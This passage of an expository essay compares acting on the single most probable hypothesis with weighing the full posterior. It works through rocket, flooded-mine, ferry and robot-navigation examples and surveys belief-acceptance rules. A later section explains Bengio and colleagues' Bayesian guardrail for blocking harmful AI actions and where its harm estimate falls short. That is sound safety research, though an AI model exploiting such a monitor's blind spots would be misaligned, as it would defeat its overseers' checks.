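She may be slow to learn her mistake from experience. The chance that her first six launches all succeed is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and that would put her 60 points ahead of a Bayesian who cancelled every time.

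### How large the loss can be

The regret of an act is the expected utility lost by taking it instead of the best one. Let a be the act that the MAP reasoner chooses and b the act with the highest expected utility. Her regret is

Σ p(w|Δ) [u(b, w) − u(a, w)]

Under the MAP hypothesis w*, b can't do better than a, because she chose a for being the best act there. That term is therefore zero or negative. Under any other hypothesis, b can beat a by at most R, the difference between the best and worst possible utilities. These other hypotheses have a combined probability of 1 − m, where m is the peak mass, so

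regret ≤ (1 − m) × R

For the rocket, the bound is 0.1 × 510 = 51, and the actual regret is 41. Most of the difference comes from the successful launches, which contribute 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. If a successful launch were worth only 0.1, the bound would be 50.01 and the regret 49.91. Making the gain even smaller brings the regret as close to the bound as we like.

The regret is therefore worst when the acts hardly differ under the MAP hypothesis but differ a lot under the others. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) describes a case in which a program chooses which zone to watch for automated vehicles. If the most likely state is that all the vehicles are in zone 3, which no camera covers, every choice of camera is equally good in that state. A program that considers only this state may watch zone 1, although the vehicles are more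 likely to be in zone 2 or zone 4, on either side of zone 3, than in zone 1. Giving any weight to the less likely states would have broken the tie.

Even with a high peak mass m, the bound on regret grows in proportion to the range of utilities. With m = 0.999 and a range of 1,000,000, the regret can still be nearly 1,000. MAP's error about the probability of a sentence is at most 1 − m because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but utilities have no fixed range.

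The same inequality gives a test for when MAP is safe. If the chosen act beats every alternative by at least g under the MAP hypothesis, the regret is zero whenever m × g is at least (1 − m) × R. With m = 0.9, g must be at least a ninth of the range R. For the rocket that is about 57, but g is only 10. The test assumes that the chosen act does as badly as possible under every other hypothesis, so an act that fails it may still be the best one.

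### The act that is probably best

We might try to improve on MAP by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses under which each act is best, then choosing the act with the highest total. In the stopped machine example, a power cut is the most probable single cause, so the MAP reasoner rings the electricity company. But pump and valve failures both call for a mechanic, and together they are more probable than a power cut. Calling a mechanic is therefore the better decision if the two possible mistakes are about equally bad.

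It doesn't help with the rocket, because launching is the best act with probability 0.9. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, make the same point with a driver at a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best thing to do in light of all the facts, yet the driver shouldn't do it. They use the example against G. E. Moore's suggestion that we may be justified in saying that we ought to do something as long as that is probably true.

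If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of another car, speeding through could be reasonable, even though the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. Kolodny and MacFarlane, following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, explain that knowing which act is best in each case gives us only an order, whereas a decision under uncertainty depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Both MAP and the rule based on grouping use only the order.

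### An act that is best under no hypothesis

In the rocket case, the MAP reasoner would have made the right choice if she had backed the other hypothesis. In other cases, backing a different hypothesis would not help. Kolodny and MacFarlane discuss a puzzle from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan's 1980 book. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is coming. We have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other one and drowns anyone there. If we block neither, the water half fills both shafts and drowns only the miner lowest down.

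The original puzzle gives no probabilities. Suppose the miners are in shaft A with probability 0.6:

| Act | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The MAP reasoner blocks shaft A and gives up three lives on average. She would never leave both shafts open, whatever the probabilities, because that is the second-best act under both hypotheses. She switches from blocking A to blocking B when the probability of shaft A falls below one half. The Bayesian leaves both shafts open unless one has a probability above 0.9.

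Looking for the act that is probably best wouldn't help her either, since we know for certain that blocking neither is not the best act in light of all the facts. Insurance works the same way. Someone whose house won't burn down does better without a policy, and someone whose house will burn down does better with a policy for twice as much, if the insurer would sell her one. Moderate cover is best only for someone who doesn't know whether her house will burn down.

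#### Reasoning to the wrong shaft

Kolodny and MacFarlane are mainly interested in the logic of the miners case. It seems natural to accept that if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block A, and that if they are in shaft B, we ought to block B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that we ought to block A or we ought to block B. But we ought to block neither.

Kolodny and MacFarlane's solution is to reject modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", for some conditionals that contain "ought". They say most everyday uses of the rule remain sound. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, replies that a theory can solve the puzzle and keep modus ponens. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2026) starts from Kolodny and MacFarlane's two main demands: that the meaning of "ought" be relative to a body of information, and that modus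 ponens fail for it.

Almost any moral view implies that we should block neither shaft, so the dispute is over how to explain that result. The case also shows where MAP reasoning goes wrong. The MAP reasoner accepts "the miners are in shaft A", combines it with "if the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block A", and concludes that we ought to block A. MAP was attractive partly because it let her use ordinary logic on her beliefs, but here that logic leads her to risk ten lives to save one more. The conditional is good advice for someone who has found out where the miners are, but the MAP reasoner has only guessed.

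In a variant of the puzzle, an adviser knows more than we do about the water but doesn't know where the miners are. He can see that if we leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse, sealing off A and flooding B. If we block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide equally between the shafts. If we block B, all the water will go into A. Blocking A therefore saves nine miners for certain, while leaving both shafts open saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B.

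Kolodny and MacFarlane use this case to argue that it isn't enough to distinguish what we ought to do given all the facts from what we ought to do given our own evidence. The case is also a problem for MAP. With the same probabilities, a MAP reasoner who has heard the adviser leaves both shafts open and saves six on average. Before she heard him, she would have blocked A, which would have saved nine by luck.

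### Paying to find out

Now suppose the company can test the rocket before launching it. The test costs 1 and always gives the right answer. The company can launch if the rocket passes and cancel if it fails, so the plan is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

This is 8 more than cancelling, and 49 more than launching without a test.

A reasoner who is certain that the rocket is sound, by contrast, expects it to pass the test, after which she would launch it just as she would have without the test. She therefore values the test at (10 − 1) − 10 = −1. Whatever the price, she values the test at minus that amount, so she has no reason to accept even a free one. Information is worth paying for only if it might change what we do, and someone who treats her best guess as true is certain that it won't.

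She may make this mistake even if she has kept the full posterior. If someone else ran the test and the rocket failed, she would update her probabilities, switch to the other hypothesis and cancel. But she doesn't look for evidence herself.

We can see how often this matters by varying the probability p that the rocket is sound. Launching is worth 510p − 500, testing first is worth 10p − 1, and cancelling is worth 0.

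| Probability that the rocket is sound | Best act | MAP reasoner's act |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Cancel | Cancel |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Test | Cancel |
| 0.5 to 0.998 | Test | Launch |
| Above 0.998 | Launch | Launch |

The MAP reasoner is right only when the probability that the rocket is sound is near 0 or 1. Between 0.1 and 0.5, she makes the opposite error and discards a rocket that has a fair chance of being sound.

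A test can also be too weak to help a Bayesian. Suppose it never fails a sound rocket but misses one fault in five. A rocket that passes is then sound with probability 0.9/0.92, or 0.978, just below the 0.98 needed to launch. She would cancel whatever the result, so she shouldn't pay for the test. If it missed only one fault in ten, launching after a pass would be worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average, or 3 after paying for the test.

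The same choice comes up often in robotics. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Shani, 2024) gives the example of a robot on ground that may be unstable. The robot can scan the ground, then move fast over the stable parts, or it can skip the scan and move slowly everywhere. The better option depends on how likely the ground is to be unstable, how long a scan takes and how bad it is to cross an unstable patch.

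### When a single estimate is enough

Acting on a single hypothesis is sometimes as good as weighing them all. The simplest case is when the same act is best under every hypothesis that still has a positive probability. For example, the mechanic should switch the stopped machine off at the wall before opening it, whether the cause is the power, the pump or the valve. An act with the highest value under every such hypothesis also has the highest expected value, whatever their probabilities, so it remains the best choice even when the most probable hypothesis has a low probability.

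A less obvious case comes from control engineering. Suppose a ferry is x metres east of the middle of a channel. The pilot can move it a metres west, and the cost of being off-centre is the square of the remaining distance, (x − a)². She doesn't know x exactly. Her posterior is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 10. The expected cost is

(30 − a)² + 100

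The 100 is the variance of her posterior, and steering doesn't change it. She should therefore move 30 metres west, exactly as if she knew the ferry was 30 metres off. Engineers and economists call this certainty equivalence.

With squared loss, the best estimate is the mean, so MAP gets the right answer here only because a bell curve peaks at its mean. Suppose instead that the ferry is in the middle with probability 0.6 and 50 metres east with probability 0.4. The mean is 20 metres east, and moving 20 metres west gives an expected loss of 600. The MAP pilot stays where she is, with an expected loss of 1,000. Under squared loss, using the peak instead of the mean always adds the square of the distance between them to the expected loss, here 20² = 400.

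The result extends to a whole voyage if three conditions hold. The ferry's next position must be a weighted sum of its present position, the steering and some Gaussian noise, with weights that the pilot knows. Her instrument readings must also be weighted sums, of the ferry's position and Gaussian noise, with known weights. And the costs, including any cost of steering, must be quadratic, like the squared distance. Steering then shifts the bell curve left or right without changing its width. The pilot learns as much on one course as on any other, so she gains nothing by steering in order to learn.

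These conditions rule out all the problems in the earlier examples, but they are easy to break. If there are rocks to the east, straying east is worse than straying the same distance west, so the pilot should steer further west than her mean estimate suggests. If her readings are better near a buoy, a detour past it may be worthwhile.

Even with a bell curve, acting on the most probable value isn't the best choice if the uncertainty is about how strongly the rudder acts. Suppose the pilot knows that the ferry is 30 metres off, but a turn meant to move it a metres actually moves it k × a metres, where k has a mean and peak of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If she treats k as 1, she will aim for 30 metres, with an expected squared error of 225. Aiming for 24 metres lowers this to 180, the minimum, because a smaller turn reduces the effect of the uncertainty in k.

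### Robots that act on their most likely position

Robotics has given researchers many chances to compare acting on the best guess with acting on the full posterior. A robot can rarely determine its exact position in a building because its sensors are noisy, its wheels slip, and corridors can look alike. Researchers usually model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of a set of states (such as positions), a set of actions that change the state with known probabilities, a set of observations that depend on the state, and a reward for each action in each state. The robot's posterior over the states is called its belief state.

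By the mid-1990s, roboticists were using probabilities to track a robot's position but had done little work on how to choose actions from them. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996), in *Acting Uncertainty*, treated this problem as a POMDP. Finding the best policy is in general intractable, so they compared simpler strategies in simulation and on a robot. The most direct is the most-likely-state heuristic, in which the robot takes the action that would be best if it were in its most probable position. The robot therefore acts on the MAP hypothesis, which it recomputes after every observation.

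A robot that used this method won a 1994 contest to navigate an artificial office. Its program stored a weight for every possible position and planned a route from the most likely one. It planned again if new readings made a position off that route the most likely. For a ten-step plan with four possible actions at each step, such a program has to search about a million sequences. Planning in advance for each of 15 possible readings at every step would increase that to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

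This method suits an office corridor because a wrong guess usually leads only to a short detour, so the range of utilities is small. The robot's designers warned that the method could be deadly in a building with staircases, where the robot might do something irreversible before discovering its mistake. They also made an exception at the goal. If the robot seemed to have reached the right door but the second most likely position was also quite probable, it drove to the end of the corridor to find out where it was, and then came back.

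In *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression*, Roy, Gordon and Thrun (2011) tested what happens without such an exception. In their first problem, a simulated agent is in one of two circular corridors and has to declare when it has reached a goal. One of its actions reveals which corridor it is in. An agent using the most-likely-state heuristic has no reason to take that action, because it acts as if it already knows. It guessed the corridor and was right only about half the time. A planner that took the uncertainty into account earned about twice as much reward.

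Their second problem uses a model of a real corridor. The robot starts at one of two places and can't tell which way it is facing. It receives 1,000 points for declaring the goal in the right place, loses 1,000 for declaring it in the wrong place, and loses 1 for each move. The most-likely-state heuristic declared the goal in the wrong place about 50% of the time, so its gains and losses from declaring roughly cancel out, leaving only the points lost for moving. The better planner sent the robot past the goal to a laboratory door, where it could tell which way it was facing, and then back. Even a hundred extra moves would lose only 100 points, which is small compared with an even chance of losing 1,000.

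In a large open room, where the robot's sensors reached only two metres, the better planner kept the robot close to a wall so that it didn't get lost. A conventional controller sent the robot the shorter way across the middle, and it drifted off course and stopped in the wrong place.

Roy and colleagues' results also show that it isn't enough to know how uncertain the robot is. A method that aims to reach the goal with as little uncertainty as possible, as measured by entropy, did very badly in the problem with two corridors. It could not distinguish a robot that is uncertain only about which corridor it is in from one that is uncertain only about its position along the corridor, although the two need to act differently.

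### Planning with the whole belief

A planner that uses the whole belief state has to find a good action for each of infinitely many possible posteriors. According to Roy and colleagues, exact methods typically couldn't handle more than a few hundred states, whereas a map of a building may have thousands. Later methods therefore compromise between acting on the best guess and solving the problem exactly.

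One of the shortcuts that need the least computation, called QMDP, works out how well each action would turn out in each state and averages the results, weighted by the probability of each state. But it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. A second shortcut keeps the full posterior but assumes that each future observation will be the most probable one. MIT's lecture slides *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025) still teach this approximation alongside the most-likely-state one.

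The rocket shows how they differ. Suppose the company can also postpone its decision for a day, which costs 0.1 and reveals nothing. Cancelling is worth 0 to all four planners, and they value the other options as follows:

| Planner | Launch now | Test first | Postpone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely state | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | Launch |
| QMDP | −41 | 8 | 8.9 | Postpone |
| Most likely observation | −41 | 9 | 8.9 | Test |
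| Full belief state | −41 | 8 | 7.9 | Test |

QMDP avoids the disaster, and it would also leave both of the miners' shafts open. But it assumes that the rocket's condition will be known tomorrow whatever is done today, so it assigns no value to the test. Tomorrow it will make the same calculation and postpone again. The planner that assumes the most likely observation does order the test. It is slightly too optimistic because it assumes the rocket will pass, and it has to plan again if the rocket fails.

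Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2006) found a similar weakness in a task where a robot has to find a person who is hiding. The person escaped when the robot used QMDP, but the robot found them when it used a point-based planner. Point-based planners save work by looking for good plans only at a sample of the beliefs the robot might have. This works because the value of any fixed plan is a weighted average over the states, so a planner can easily calculate the value of one belief's plan under another belief. In the rocket example, someone who found the best plan at only three values of p, say 0.05, 0.7 and 0.999, would have all three formulas (510p − 500, 10p − 1 and 0) and could use them to find the best act at any other value.

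Roy and colleagues reduced the work differently, by compressing the robot's beliefs. In practice, these beliefs tend to look alike, with most of the probability in one or two clusters. In two navigation problems with roughly 800 and 2,000 states, they described each belief accurately with five or six numbers and planned using those numbers.

Brooks (2007), in *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, found that planning with the whole distribution was significantly more robust on a real robot than planning with the most likely states and outcomes. Another advantage, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, is that a POMDP needs no separate rule for when to stop and gather information. Looking around and moving towards the goal are both actions, and the planner chooses whichever leads to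 more reward in the long run.

The most likely state still has a use inside such planners. Shani's planner improves its policy by simulating many attempts to reach a goal, and it needs a rough first estimate of how much each belief will cost. The estimate can come from the most likely state alone, from QMDP's average, or from Shani's own method. These are the average times, in seconds, that the planner took to settle on a good policy in three of his tests:

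| Task | Most likely state | QMDP | Shani's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out one's position in a small maze | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.38 |
| Crossing a maze with distant lookout points | 35.2 | 53.7 | 3.79 |
| Avoiding hidden monsters on a grid | 128.5 | 246.9 | 37.2 |

The times for the first two methods leave out some initial computation. In the small maze, the robot senses the walls around it as it goes, so it gets information with almost no extra effort, and the crudest estimate is the fastest. In the other two tasks, the robot has to go out of its way to make useful observations. In the larger mazes, the other methods needed more than 10,000 simulated attempts before they even explored the lookout points, while Shani's settled on a policy in fewer than 150.

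Shani's method also starts by choosing a most likely state and assuming it is the true one. But it allows an action only if the action's preconditions hold in every state the robot has not yet ruled out. A plan must therefore include the observations that would rule out the other states. For the rocket, this would mean predicting that the test will find it sound, but still running the test before the launch.

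## Keeping several hypotheses, or reopening the question

Someone who can't work with the full posterior can still keep a short list of the most probable hypotheses, or decide from a few drawn at random, instead of relying on only one. If an unlikely hypothesis would be dangerous to overlook, she can look for it deliberately.

### Keeping whatever is close to the best

Suppose Nadia finds a damp patch on her bedroom ceiling. She gives probability 0.50 to a cracked roof tile, 0.30 to a leaking pipe, 0.15 to condensation and 0.05 to a blocked gutter. A MAP reasoner would accept that a cracked tile is the cause, even though that hypothesis is as likely to be false as true.

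Lin and Kelly's odds-threshold rule compares every hypothesis with the best one. For a chosen factor t greater than 1, we reject a hypothesis h if

p(h) / p(h*) < 1/t

where h* is the MAP hypothesis. We then accept that one of the remaining hypotheses is true. With t = 3, Nadia rejects anything less than a third as probable as the tile. The pipe is 0.6 times as probable, so it survives, while condensation (0.3 times) and the gutter (0.1 times) do not. She believes that the cause is the tile or the pipe, which has probability 0.80.

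If Nadia lowers the factor t below 0.50/0.30, or about 1.67, only the tile remains. On any finite list with a single best hypothesis, the rule gives the MAP answer once t is close enough to 1. If she raises t to 10 or more, all four hypotheses remain and she has accepted nothing new.

Now a roofer tells her that the tiles are sound. The probabilities of the other three causes rise to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Condensation is half as probable as the best hypothesis, so Nadia believes that the cause is the pipe or condensation. She has given up her earlier belief in "the tile or the pipe", although the news didn't contradict it. This violates Preservation, as in the story of Nogot and Havit. A MAP reasoner would come to believe that the cause is the pipe.

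Nadia can revise her beliefs this way without remembering her probabilities, as long as she remembers which causes were more than three times as probable as which others. The tile ranked above condensation and the gutter, and the pipe ranked above the gutter. News that rules out some causes leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, so the ranking remains correct. With three hypotheses and a factor of 3, there are only nineteen possible rankings. Lin and Kelly also prove that a rule must compare odds if it works from a ranking of the hypotheses, tracks conditioning, and never drops an answer because the probabilities have moved straight towards it.

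The factor can differ between hypotheses, and we can also give more weight to more informative ones. Quantum mechanics is much more informative than "some other theory is true", so we might accept it even if the vaguer hypothesis is somewhat more probable. Isaac Levi had proposed such rules earlier, but he rejected the simple version with one factor because he saw no justification for it in decision theory. This lack of justification is a real problem, because the rule gives Nadia no way to choose between a factor of 3 and a factor of 30.

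### Keeping what further evidence is unlikely to overturn

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory instead selects stable hypotheses. A hypothesis is stable if its probability is above one half and would stay above one half whatever we learned, provided it was consistent with the hypothesis.

For a group of hypotheses, this means that each member must be more probable than all the hypotheses outside the group combined, because the most damaging news would rule out every member except the least probable one and leave all the outsiders. In Nadia's case, the tile alone fails the test because its probability is 0.50 and the other hypotheses also total 0.50. "The tile or the pipe" passes because the pipe, the less probable of the two, has a probability of 0.30, while condensation and the gutter total 0.20.

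There may be several stable groups. *Beliefs, buses and lotteries* (Staffel, 2015) gives an example with six worlds of probability 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The first two form the smallest stable group, which totals 0.8, and adding the third gives another, which totals 0.91. If a reasoner's strongest belief is that one of the first two worlds is actual, she believes exactly the sentences whose probability is at least 0.8. She therefore has a threshold for belief and can still reason from her beliefs by classical logic. She avoids the lottery paradox because the threshold depends on how the probabilities are distributed.

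In Leitgeb's earlier version, the reasoner always uses the smallest stable group. This gives the same beliefs as MAP whenever the peak mass m is above one half, because the most probable hypothesis is then stable by itself. When m is lower, the reasoner keeps more hypotheses. With big-stepped probabilities, the k most probable hypotheses form a stable group for every k.

The three rules lead Nadia to different beliefs:

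| Rule | At first | After the roofer's visit |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | Tile (0.50) | Pipe (0.60) |
| Odds threshold with factor 3 | Tile or pipe (0.80) | Pipe or condensation (0.90) |
| Smallest stable group | Tile or pipe (0.80) | Pipe (0.60) |

Stability has a drawback when beliefs change. Suppose that instead of hearing about the tiles, Nadia learns that the gutter is clear. The probability of the tile rises to 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, so if she recalculates, she will accept that the tile is the cause. But if she revises her beliefs directly, they stay the same, because she already believed that the cause was the tile or the pipe.

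In *Probabilistic Stability*, Mierzewski (2018) explains that Lin and Kelly's no-go theorem applies to Leitgeb's rule, and shows that raising the stability threshold above one half doesn't generally solve the problem. He also finds a case in which the two methods agree. Suppose Nadia has forgotten her probabilities and remembers only how the stable groups ranked the causes. If she assigns new probabilities as evenly as that ranking allows, the tile and the pipe become equally probable, and finding the gutter clear gives her no reason to prefer either.

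#### An objection to both rules

We might want an acceptance rule that tracks conditioning and never accepts a proposition less probable than its denial. Neither the odds-threshold rule nor the stability rule does both.

Suppose Clara holds four tickets in a lottery and 99 other people hold one each. If we learned that the winner would be either Clara or Dev, one of the other entrants, her probability of winning would be 0.8, and we would accept under both rules that she will win. The same is true if we replace Dev with any other entrant. Before we learn anything, Clara's probability of winning is only 4/103, or about 0.04. Under the odds-threshold rule with factor 3, we already accept that she will win, because each other entrant is only a quarter as likely to win. Under the stability rule, we sensibly accept only that someone will win, but then our beliefs don't track conditioning.

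A larger factor t would help the odds-threshold rule. With N hypotheses, whatever we accept has a probability of at least t/(t + N − 1), so a factor of 99 guarantees a probability of at least one half with a hundred entrants. But for the rule to keep tracking conditioning, we would have to use the same factor after all but two entrants had dropped out, and we would then suspend judgement even at odds of 90 to 1.

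Choosing a different factor would not remove the conflict. If we accept Clara's win given "Clara or Dev", and given every other pair that includes her, then the Or rule requires us to accept it given that any of the hundred may win. A rule that tracks conditioning, accepts the favourite at 4 to 1, and never accepts an improbable claim must therefore violate the Or rule.

#### Buses and lotteries

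Staffel raises a different problem, which concerns two constraints that other philosophers have defended: it is irrational to believe outright that a lottery ticket will lose, or to believe anything outright on purely statistical evidence. Suppose a bus hits your car at night. In one version, all you know is that 90% of the local buses are blue. In the other, half are blue, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says the one that hit you was blue. The probability that a blue bus hit you is 0.9 in both, but many people think you should believe it only in the second, and courts often make a similar distinction.

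Leitgeb can explain the first version by treating each of the hundred buses as a separate hypothesis. Because they are all equally probable, no smaller group is stable, and you believe only that one of them hit you. But this explanation depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and it doesn't work for every lottery. If ten people each have a 1% chance of winning and there is a 90% chance that nobody wins, "nobody wins" is stable by itself, so on this theory we should believe that each ticket will lose. Staffel concludes that a defender of the theory must either add further constraints, which would then provide the whole explanation, or accept that the theory is not about belief in the ordinary sense.

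This is less of a problem for someone who only wants to approximate the posterior. She should take the same bet on the colour of the bus whether she has a witness or a count of buses.

### Drawing a few hypotheses at random

Another way to avoid working with the whole posterior is to draw a few hypotheses from it, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and choose the action that would be best under most of them. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) calculates how well this works.

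Suppose there are two options, and one is right with probability 0.7. Someone who knows this and always picks that option is right 70% of the time. Someone who draws one hypothesis and follows it is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With three draws and a majority vote, she is right 61% of the time. If we average over decisions of every difficulty, treating all probabilities from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely, the success rates are:

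| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| One draw | 67% |
| Three draws | 70% |
| Full posterior | 75% |

The first draw therefore gives two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

Drawing a hypothesis also takes time that the reasoner could spend on other decisions. Suppose each act takes five seconds and each draw takes one, and she gains a point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer. With one draw per decision, she makes 600 decisions an hour and gains 200 points. With three draws, she makes 450 decisions and gains only 180. With this scoring, Vul and colleagues found that one draw is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing. More draws are better when drawing is faster relative to acting or when there are more options. In the range they tested, which included decisions with up to 32 options, the best number of draws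 reached 75.

They argue that people may decide this way. In one classification experiment, the pooled answers of more than a hundred participants matched the Bayesian average, but each person seemed to use only one or a few rules, and the more probable rules were more common. Vul and colleagues also compared 25 studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. People appeared to use more draws when a good strategy could earn more money, with a correlation of 0.61. Vul and colleagues inferred the number of draws from people's choices, so other explanations are possible, but people did choose more nearly optimally in the studies with higher stakes.

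A random draw from the posterior can do better than MAP when several less probable hypotheses agree. In the stopped machine example, the MAP reasoner denies that a part has failed and is right with probability 0.4. Someone who follows a single draw is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If she takes more draws and follows the majority, her success rate approaches 0.6, the rate for someone who uses the full posterior. Voting over a language model's lines of reasoning works the same way.

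A few draws offer little protection against a rare disaster. In the rocket example, the chance of a fault is 10%, so someone who draws ten hypotheses will see no fault 35% of the time and launch. She needs 44 draws to bring this below 1%. If the chance of a fault were 0.1% and the loss 50,000, she should still cancel, but she would need about 4,600 draws to be as safe. The calculations that favour one draw assume that all mistakes are equally bad.

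One remedy is to draw the extreme cases more often than they occur and give each one less weight in the average. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that something like this may explain why extreme events come to mind so easily. This tendency may be a reasonable use of limited time, although psychologists usually call it a bias.

### Acting on the most worrying plausible hypothesis

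A more direct way to guard against disaster is to look for a dangerous hypothesis that is reasonably probable and act as if it were true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* as a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high.

They introduce it with the example of a committee. Each member has a different theory of the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One theory is true, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the one who is right may be outvoted. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member estimates, the true probability can't be higher.

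In practice, some theories are far more plausible than others, and a very implausible one shouldn't be able to block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore choose the theory τ with the largest value of

p(τ|D) × p(harm | action, τ)

where D is the data, and use that theory's estimate of the harm. Suppose a program proposes to release water from a dam:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
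|---|---|---|---|
| The channel is clear | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| The channel is partly blocked | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| The flood bank has a crack | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

MAP gives a probability of harm of 0.01, and averaging over the posterior gives 0.075. The cautious rule selects the blocked channel, so it gives 0.60.

This estimate is guaranteed to be high enough if the true theory has the highest posterior. The selected theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so its probability of harm is at least as large. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it from then on. They assume that the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, that the set of theories is countable, and that the true theory is in the set and has a prior above zero.

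By then, however, the MAP hypothesis is the true theory, and its estimate of the harm is correct. We need caution earlier, when the leading theory may still be false, and the cautious estimate can be too low then. If the flood bank does have a crack, the true probability of harm is 0.90, not 0.60.

A simpler version is to keep every theory above some minimum probability and take the highest estimate of harm among them. If we keep the first two theories, which together have probability 0.98, we can be 98% confident that the true probability of harm is at most 0.60. If we keep all three, we can be certain that it is at most 0.90. The tighter bound is less reliable, a trade-off that Bengio and colleagues also describe in their own results. They have tested those results only in toy settings where a computer can do the Bayesian calculation exactly. The simulations agreed with the results, according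 to Bengio in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

Caution can improve on MAP even without probabilities of harm. With the ten miners, if we judge each act by its worst result under either hypothesis, we leave both shafts open and save nine. But judging acts this way can forgo a worthwhile gain when the possible loss is modest. If a failed launch lost only 20 instead of 500, launching would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, but someone who always plans for a faulty rocket would not launch.

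Related work on AI guardrails averages over hypotheses instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers two equally good explanations of the data, only one of which implies that an action is harmful. It argues that a program should estimate the overall probability of harm, because choosing either explanation would be arbitrary and overconfident. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it abstains, and withholds the answer if the difference is above a set limit.

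Comparing an action with abstaining is an improvement, because doing nothing can also be dangerous. Suppose keeping the water behind the dam would cause harm with probability 0.05. Releasing it would cause harm with probability 0.075, so the odds of harm are only about 1.5 times as high. A rule based only on the 0.60 might let the dam overflow.

### When to treat a hypothesis as settled

All these methods require keeping more than one possibility in mind, and nobody can do that for every question. Someone planning a journey that depends on ten uncertain yes-or-no questions, such as whether the station is open, faces 1,024 combinations of answers. If eight of the questions each have an answer with probability 0.99, she can assume those answers and consider only the four combinations for the other two questions. If the eight are independent, all her assumptions are true with probability 0.92,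 so by the earlier bound her regret is at most 8% of the range of utilities.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1985 that even a Bayesian has reason to accept some statements outright, because doing so simplifies her decisions. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder (2011) made this idea central to their account of belief. On their view, to believe something is to be disposed to treat it as true in one's reasoning by default. The traveller doesn't have to decide each morning whether to worry about the station, but she can override the default when she has reason to.

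Julia Staffel found a difficulty with this in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019). Suppose the traveller learns several things while taking for granted that the station is open, and then has to reopen that question. To find the right probabilities, she would have to work out what each piece of news implied if the station were closed. That may be as much work as she was trying to avoid. If she takes a shortcut, her beliefs and probabilities may no longer be consistent with each other.

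Jeffrey thought that we should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. In a 1956 paper, he replied to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who had argued that scientists must make value judgements because the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey agreed that the evidence needed depends on this, but he pointed out that a scientist can't foresee every use of a result. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single standard of acceptance is right for every use. He thought that the scientist who tests the vaccine should report the probability that it is safe and let each user decide.

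This is a strong argument about results that other people will use. It is weaker for a person's private plans, where she usually knows how she will use the answer and has limited time to think. Jeffrey's scientist also has to calculate a probability, which may depend on many assumptions she has treated as settled.

Philosophers who think we need outright beliefs disagree about what should happen when the stakes rise. Suppose Omar is 95% confident that the local chemist is open until six, and phoning to check takes a minute. If he is going for toothpaste, a wasted trip would lose him ten minutes, so the expected loss from not phoning is half a minute, and he just goes. If he is collecting urgent medicine, he should phone, although his evidence about the opening hours is the same.

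On one view, Omar no longer believes that the chemist is open. In the later version of Leitgeb's theory, as Staffel describes it, the stakes help to determine which stable group a person believes, so a higher threshold might exclude this belief. A belief he can't use in his reasoning would seem to have lost its purpose. On the other view, he still believes it and has only stopped relying on it. In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman similarly distinguished belief, which should depend on the evidence, from what we take for granted when making a particular plan. It seems odd that Omar could lose a belief about a shop's opening hours when he remembers a prescription and regain it when he learns that his sister has already collected the medicine.

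Omar phones on either view, so the dispute makes little difference to what he should do. It matters more when he passes the belief on. If his sister needs the medicine and he tells her that the chemist is open until six, she can't tell that he was sure enough only for buying toothpaste. He would do better to tell her how sure he is, as Jeffrey recommended. Both views also require Omar to have some idea of how uncertain he is. Someone who has kept only the MAP hypothesis can't notice that a belief was good enough for one purpose but not for another.

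### Five checks before relying on the best hypothesis

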